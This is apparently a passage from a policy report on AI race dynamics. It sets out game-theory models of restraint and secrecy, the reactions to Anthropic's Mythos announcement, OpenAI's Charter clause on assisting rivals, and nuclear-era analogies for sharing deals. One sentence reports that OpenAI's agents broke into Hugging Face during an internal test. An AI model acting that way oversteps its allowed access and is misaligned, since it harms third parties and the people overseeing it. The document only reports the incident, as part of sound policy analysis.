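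The cases only weakly support the theory, but they suggest that the effect of information depends on who provides it, whether the rival can check it, and what the rival expects the leader to do with its advantage.

### Hidden models and mutual restraint

Knowing where rivals stand is more useful when competitors can watch each other and respond, as the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Each may hold its development to the pace of safety research because it knows the other will start racing if it goes faster.

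The two economists then suppose that a firm's newest model stays hidden for a fixed time before release, so a firm that breaks away can race unseen for that long. If a firm doing safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm, a one-year delay lets the racing firm build a lead equal to half a year of full-speed development. That lead is secure by the time its rival finds out and responds.

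Whether firms can sustain restraint depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, restraint fails even if no models are hidden. If it is high, firms can sustain restraint however long models stay hidden, because racing is a bad idea even when nobody is watching. If it is moderate, restraint lasts only if models stay hidden for a short enough time.

This calculation uses the profit figures from the earlier example and assumes that future profits lose 10% of their value with each year of delay. If racing ahead of safety research carries a 2.6% annual risk of disaster, firms can keep up mutual restraint only if models stay hidden for no more than about two months. At 3%, the limit is about 11 months, and at 5%, it is nearly five years. Small differences in how dangerous companies think AI is could therefore determine whether secrecy undermines restraint.

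Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. This would shorten the hidden period without publishing anything that helps a rival copy the model. The suggestion looks even better if hidden models can be dangerous before release, which Fudenberg and Koh assume they can't be. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

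Hidden models matter less in the short term if firms don't intend to restrain themselves. The result supports openness between companies that are trying to cooperate, but it doesn't show that a leader should tell a hostile rival how far ahead it is.

### Announcing a model without releasing it

When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability and shared a limited version with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. A Chinese technology writer quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* pointed out that Anthropic wouldn't let people use its strongest model but told them exactly how strong it was.

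Few Chinese commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos, according to ChinaTalk, and there were good reasons to believe the claims. Anthropic said the model had found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program. Companies with their own security experts were also using the model. A developer with a weak model could not easily support a claim to be ahead by finding old flaws that everyone else had missed.

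Someone can make a boast without having the capability, so it isn't a believable signal. Khrushchev gave up nothing by talking about missiles, and he could have said the same without having any. *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Japanese and a Chinese company claimed that their new cybersecurity models were as powerful as Mythos. The claims may be true, but they rest on the companies' own word. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, announced that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. He also offered only his word, and his claim is even harder to check because it is a prediction.

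Announcements can discourage rivals who believe them. The Chinese publication Founder Park, also quoted by ChinaTalk, expected trailing companies to struggle if leaders stopped selling their best models. The trailing companies could no longer train on the leaders' output and would find it harder even to learn how the best AI solves problems. Thorbecke writes in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek" moment because it reminded them that American companies were still ahead.

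But no major Chinese developer is known to have quit as a result. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI after Anthropic said that Mythos was getting closer to it. When the US government ordered Anthropic that month to keep foreigners away from Mythos and a related model, Anthropic disabled access. Z.ai quickly launched its most advanced model and promised to make it open. Tang said the model would reach some users at 5:21, apparently mocking the time Anthropic said it had received the order, and Z.ai's shares jumped.

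These are commercial responses, so they are little evidence about safety. DeepSeek released V4 later in April without safety results, but it had also released R1 without them. Nobody has shown that a trailing company tested its models less because of Mythos.

Governments reacted more visibly. ChinaTalk describes the result in Washington as close to compulsory approval for the most capable models. In July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limiting foreign access to their country's best models, and President Xi Jinping called for risk warnings, emergency plans and continued human control of AI. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private fear in China of an American model that it couldn't use. The news seems to have made Beijing take the dangers of AI more seriously and worry more about being behind.

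Anthropic described a dangerous model openly, and two months later its own government cut off many of its customers. Other leading companies could conclude that it is better to say less. In a fictional scenario, ChinaTalk imagines developers holding back their models' scores on hacking tests to stay below Mythos. If that happened, outsiders could no longer tell whether a developer had a weaker model or was understating what its model could do.

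Reactions to OpenAI's Astra are harder to interpret. OpenAI also described this model's hacking skills before releasing it. The best-known allegation is that trailing companies responded by copying it, but nobody has proved this. Soon after the release, Amodei called for a general slowdown, so later Chinese statements mix reactions to Astra with reactions to his call.

### When talk of a lead is provocative

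Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state newspaper China Daily treated Amodei's call as a trick by American companies to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies and keep investors excited. The newspaper complained that a global safety plan without China wasn't global. A leading company that says it is worried may be sincere, but a statement that would help it commercially is weak evidence either way. China Daily has its own reasons to reject limits on Chinese companies, though it did support talks between the two governments on shared risks.

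Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, reacted more personally in a blog post of 13 September that spread widely in China, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expects AI to match his specialist work within a year, and says that if he refused to help, other companies would build the same thing anyway. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compares that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

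In the terms of the race models, Liu's enmity is close to 1. His post is one employee's opinion, and DeepSeek hasn't endorsed it, though Zhang notes that the company hasn't asked him to remove it and that most online comments supported him. How much an announcement contributed is also hard to say, because Liu was responding to years of American export controls and Amodei's accusations against China as well as to the models' capabilities.

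A rival has more to fear from a permanent lead than from being eight months behind. A company that is eight months behind will have today's best capabilities in eight months, so losing is an inconvenience. If it expects the leader to shut everyone else out for good, losing is a disaster, and it will take bigger risks to prevent it. In the earlier calculation, raising enmity from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the risk of a shared disaster that a laggard would accept from about 2% to about 58%. An announcement could move a rival from the first figure towards the second without changing the gap.

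Rivals learn more about how far behind they are from claims about self-improving AI than from test scores. If a laggard is six months behind and both companies move at the same speed, the gap stays at six months. If the leader's AI lets it work twice as fast, the leader makes as much progress in one year as the laggard makes in two, so after a year the gap is 18 months. A laggard that expects this has a reason to hurry now, before catching up becomes impossible. If it believes catching up is already impossible, it may give up instead. Leaders can't easily control which conclusion a rival reaches.

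*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies a similar argument to governments. It finds little sign so far that China is racing to build AI far beyond human ability, and it cites research concluding that people connected with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. But it warns that China may feel forced to join in if the story becomes widely believed. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests that coming second would be worth little. The paper adds that states have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, though it doubts that a nuclear power would do so over something that still sounds like science fiction.

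The argument has limits. American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, whatever anyone says about a race. China would surely have some interest in powerful AI even without such talk. A rival may also not believe a leader that denies having a secret project, just as the Soviet Union did not believe that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme.

AI is also harder to count than missiles, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, so two sides can honestly disagree about who is ahead. The American and Chinese estimates of DeepSeek's position already differ by several months. Each government could choose the estimate that suits it, such as the larger gap if it wanted to spend more on AI.

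A leader that wants to make rivals more careful probably does better to publish what its model can do and how to defend against it than to publish its rank. A laggard can use warnings about software flaws whether or not it believes it is losing, and outside testers can confirm the warnings. Rank matters mainly to a rival deciding whether to fight for first place.

None of this deals with Liu's complaint, however. He wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and he says he stays at DeepSeek because he doesn't trust the American companies to provide that. He doesn't ask Anthropic to be more honest about its lead.

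## Offering trailing teams a share instead of a race

Liu wants access to the best AI, which a leader could offer him. A leader can share its models, research, profits or control over the finished system. A trailing team that expects such a share loses less when the leader wins, so its enmity falls.

In the earlier calculation, a laggard with an enmity of 0.9 accepted up to about a 58% risk of shared disaster to raise its chance of winning from 2% to 20%. On the same scale, where its own success is worth 1 and a disaster 0, an offer that halves its enmity to 0.45 raises the value of the leader's safe success from 0.1 to 0.55. Before accounting for the risk of disaster, careful work is then worth 0.559 to the laggard and shortcuts 0.64, so the highest risk it would accept drops to about 13%. That is a drop of much more than half because the laggard now has much more to lose in a disaster.

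The offer's effect also depends on the type of failure. If a disaster can happen only when the laggard wins, halving enmity lowers the limit from 81% to about 40%. If failure would hurt only the laggard's own project, the limit stays at 90%.

An offer this large requires the leader to give the laggard half of the difference between winning and losing. Each side would give up less under a promise that binds both. If the winner had to hand over just under a quarter of what winning is worth, winning would be worth 0.775 and losing 0.325, and the laggard would accept a risk of up to about 20%.

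The leader also benefits from offering a share. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity. With a gap of 0.4, halving enmity from 0.9 raises the leader's safety from 0.44 to 0.89, which cuts the chance of disaster from 56% to 11%.

### Giving up one technology for a share of others

These calculations assume that the laggard believes the offer. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a deal that both sides would keep even if nobody could enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

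In the model, two states accumulate basic AI knowledge, and one is ahead. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery by the more advanced state produces transformative AI, which benefits that state and hurts the other in every later period. Until then, each unit of basic knowledge brings in a steady income. A state gets all of that income if the other lacks the knowledge, and half if both have it.

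Under the pact, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing for good. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first and avoids the accidents the laggard would have caused. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research.

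Whether the pact holds depends on the gap. In Stafford and Trager's main example, this is what happens:

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks the pact, because it has a good chance of overtaking | Would keep it | Race |
| 2 | Keeps it | Keeps it | The pact holds |
| 3 or more | Would keep it | Breaks it, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat | Race |

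In this example the laggard never gives up by itself. A period of research costs it 1, plus 0.25 in expected accidents, and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.45 a period forever, or about 8.6 in today's terms, so research returns about 3.4 on average even if the laggard has no hope of reaching transformative AI. The leader loses the same 8.6 every time it hands over a discovery, which it does only while the laggard is close enough to beat it.

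The gaps at which the laggard stays out of the race depend on the income from basic knowledge. If that income is low, the laggard stays out at every gap above a certain size, either because research is no longer worthwhile or because the leader prefers sharing to suffering the laggard's accidents. If the income is in a middle range, and if discoveries are frequent, transformative AI is probably far off and the stakes are high, the pact holds only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. If the income is very high, the pact doesn't hold at any gap.

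High stakes help make the pact possible because they make the leader afraid of losing. In the example, a state loses 4 per period after the other state wins. If it lost only 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would always refuse.

Paying a laggard to stop racing sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader only pays, the gap keeps growing until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again. But payments work in some cases where sharing technology doesn't. For example, they hold up better when something unexpected tempts the laggard to race.

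Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can survive secret cheating. A laggard might do hidden research while still receiving the leader's technology, but if transformative AI is far away or accidents are common, the small chance of winning isn't worth it. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. That can work too, though the pact may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share.

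The pact doesn't lower enmity when the race ends, because the leader keeps transformative AI for itself and the laggard still suffers the loss. The gap between them is also measured in discoveries, so nobody can say whether the pact would hold for a company eight months behind.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but countries without them demanded something in exchange. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, several of these countries were capable of building a bomb. The final 1968 text promised the non-nuclear countries access to civilian nuclear technology. This fits the case where the gap between leaders and trailing countries is neither too small nor too large. However, American and Soviet security guarantees also mattered, and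 one historian they cite, Dane Swango, denies that the treaty was meant as such a bargain.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to accept something like the trailing team's side of such a deal without asking for anything in return. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". The Charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

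The clause survived October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a newer list of commitments. Index.vn, in *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, notes that this list doesn't mention stepping aside and interprets it as putting competitiveness first if necessary. But OpenAI didn't withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website in August 2026, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the clause.

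It is also unclear what would trigger the clause. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" when the company launched Astra in September 2026. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought it had arrived. If it has, no rival can get there before OpenAI, and if it hasn't, a company that treats AGI as a spiritual concept will find it hard to say when a rival is two years away.

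Brockman sounded different in an older remark, when he said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain quoted him in *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring.

The clause came closest to being tested in late 2022, when OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, according to HotNews.ro's *Război total*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they wanted a more careful company. Altman told his staff to speed up, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. The clause didn't apply because a chatbot wasn't AGI, but the episode shows how OpenAI reacted to a safety-conscious rival that might get ahead.

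A leader has no reason to invoke the clause, because nobody is ahead of it. A trailing developer decides for itself whether its rival is safe and well-intentioned enough to deserve help. The more it dislikes the rival, the less likely it is to help, so the clause works best between developers that are already not very hostile to each other. The clause would also be easier to invoke after the trailing developer had lost hope of winning, when it would have little to lose by stepping aside.

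The people who would have to decide on such an offer have other duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, reports that all but two of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and argues that this leaves the nonprofit's board conflicted between its mission and investors. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its directors would have to tell new shareholders about any decision to help a competitor.

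A leader could make the decision easier by letting rivals check how safe its models are. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) reported in September that the two companies had negotiated a deal to test each other's models, but that it collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

### Offers that rivals refused, and some they took

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the United Nations with a plan for atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would share the peaceful uses. Once controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and get rid of those it had. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

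The Soviet Union wanted the ban to come before inspections. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it then failed in the Security Council. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained American designs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union, the laggard, to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. The United States tested two in the Pacific within weeks of Baruch's speech. Stafford and Trager's pact fails when the laggard is close enough to catch up without a deal, as the Soviet Union was. Historians disagree about whether Washington expected Moscow to accept. A better offer might well have failed too, since Stalin wanted a bomb of his own.

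Western governments later had more success with individual scientists. When the Soviet Union broke up, they feared that its unpaid weapons experts would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up a centre in Moscow that would pay these experts for civilian research. It began work in 1994 and eventually funded tens of thousands of people.

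Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in such a country. Scientists with Western grants were less likely to consider it. These are only survey answers, and the scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways. The payments also missed many of their targets. In 2007 American government auditors found that more than half the scientists in the projects they reviewed under a related programme hadn't claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre.

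These scientists had lost their employer before anyone made them an offer, but AI companies have made offers to rivals that were still competing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its chief executive, and agreed to pay the company about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June. In August Google paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

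All three start-ups gave up trying to build the most capable general models. Character.AI's interim chief executive said that training them had become too expensive. So a big enough payment can persuade a trailing company to stop, at least if it is running out of money. But some of the start-ups' leaders went on to develop large models elsewhere. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, and the group that Inflection's former chief executive runs at Microsoft released a large model in 2025. These deals reduced the number of competitors without slowing the ones that remained, and none of the companies announced any safety conditions.

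### Sharing the prize or sharing the findings

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how sharing could affect the speed of a race. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use for research into stronger models. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

In Gan's baseline, a company accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger its own research adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If a rule bound all three companies, a month's delay would have to cut the hazard by only 0.25 points, because no company could gain on the others by hurrying.

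| What the companies do | Computing power for research | Time from automated programming to AI better than top scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One restrains itself, two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | about 20 months for the two racers | 57% |
| Two race, after one has left | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race, but split half the prize equally | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
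| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan considers a smaller prize without describing it as an offer to laggards, but splitting half of the prize equally has the same effect in the equations. The split gives a laggard a reason to slow down even if it can't win, and cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third.

If every company published all its research findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each company would bear its full share of the danger it added.

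If one company alone cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, it achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. In Gan's model, a delay like that would help only a little unless others followed.

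Much of the calibration is assumed. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies would put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 69 months follow from these assumptions and others, including computing power that doubles every six months. The model estimates how much different rules would slow the race if it were this fast, but doesn't show that it is.

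The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule cuts it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If racing carries a chance below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would make companies choose the half that Gan assumes, because other pressures would push them past it. AI researchers' typical estimates in surveys are 5% to 10%, though these don't assume a race at full speed. A research share of 0.06% also seems too low to be a realistic policy.

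Most importantly, the only danger in the model is that a company loses control of its own AI, so the model leaves out criminals who download the findings and foreign rivals who use them to catch up. Companies also publish late and keep some research private, which would bring back part of the contest.

### One project for everyone

A joint project would remove the race. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI and would share the benefits among its members. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes a similar idea that Altman credited to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Leading companies would merge their work or channel it through an organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.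 Altman reportedly preferred an inspection body like the IAEA, but he also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

Under other proposals, companies would share profits but stay separate. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to matter to the world economy. This costs a company almost nothing today, since such profits are unlikely. But the money would go to people in general, so a rival company would gain little. A government that feared military defeat would gain even less, because it wants security.

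### Why an offer could backfire

An offer might reward the behaviour it is meant to stop. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader pays the laggard only when the laggard is a real threat, so a state that expects such a deal has a reason to get close to the leader first. North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 amid accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, and the country tested a bomb in 2006. Generous payments for struggling AI laboratories could encourage investors to fund more of them. In Gan's model, going from three companies to four raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%.

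Shared knowledge can also leak or turn out to be more dangerous than it looked. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cited found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though another result was that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. AI is also hard to divide into safe and dangerous kinds. A leader could offer medical software with little risk, but methods that make models better programmers would also make them better hackers. Letting a trailing team use a finished model through the leader's service would reveal less than handing over the research, although the team could still train its own model on the outputs.

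A successful pact leaves one developer unchallenged, and a joint project puts the technology in one organisation. People outside the deal might be worse off even if they were safer from accidents, because no competitor would be left to offer them an alternative. Whether this is better than a race depends on how dangerous the race is and who would control the winner. In Altman's third scenario, which he called terrible, one company becomes powerful enough to destroy its rivals' chips.

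Competition law also addresses agreements between rivals to stop competing. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers, relying on the companies' public statements, accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI doesn't think its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need an exemption from competition law. A US Senate bill would protect companies that share information about dangers such as loss of control, but it would not clearly cover an agreement to divide the winnings.

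The hardest problem may be trust. A promised share of the winner's gains is worth something only if the leader honours it after winning, when the laggard has no leverage left. Companies have rewritten promises that became hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its pledge about unsafe models. Two American companies could partly solve this with an enforceable contract or by exchanging stock now. A laggard that already owns part of the leader doesn't have to rely on its generosity later.

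No court could enforce such a contract between the American and Chinese governments, so they would have to rely on small, repeated exchanges like those in Stafford and Trager's pact. An American company that wanted to share advanced technology with DeepSeek would probably need the US government's permission.
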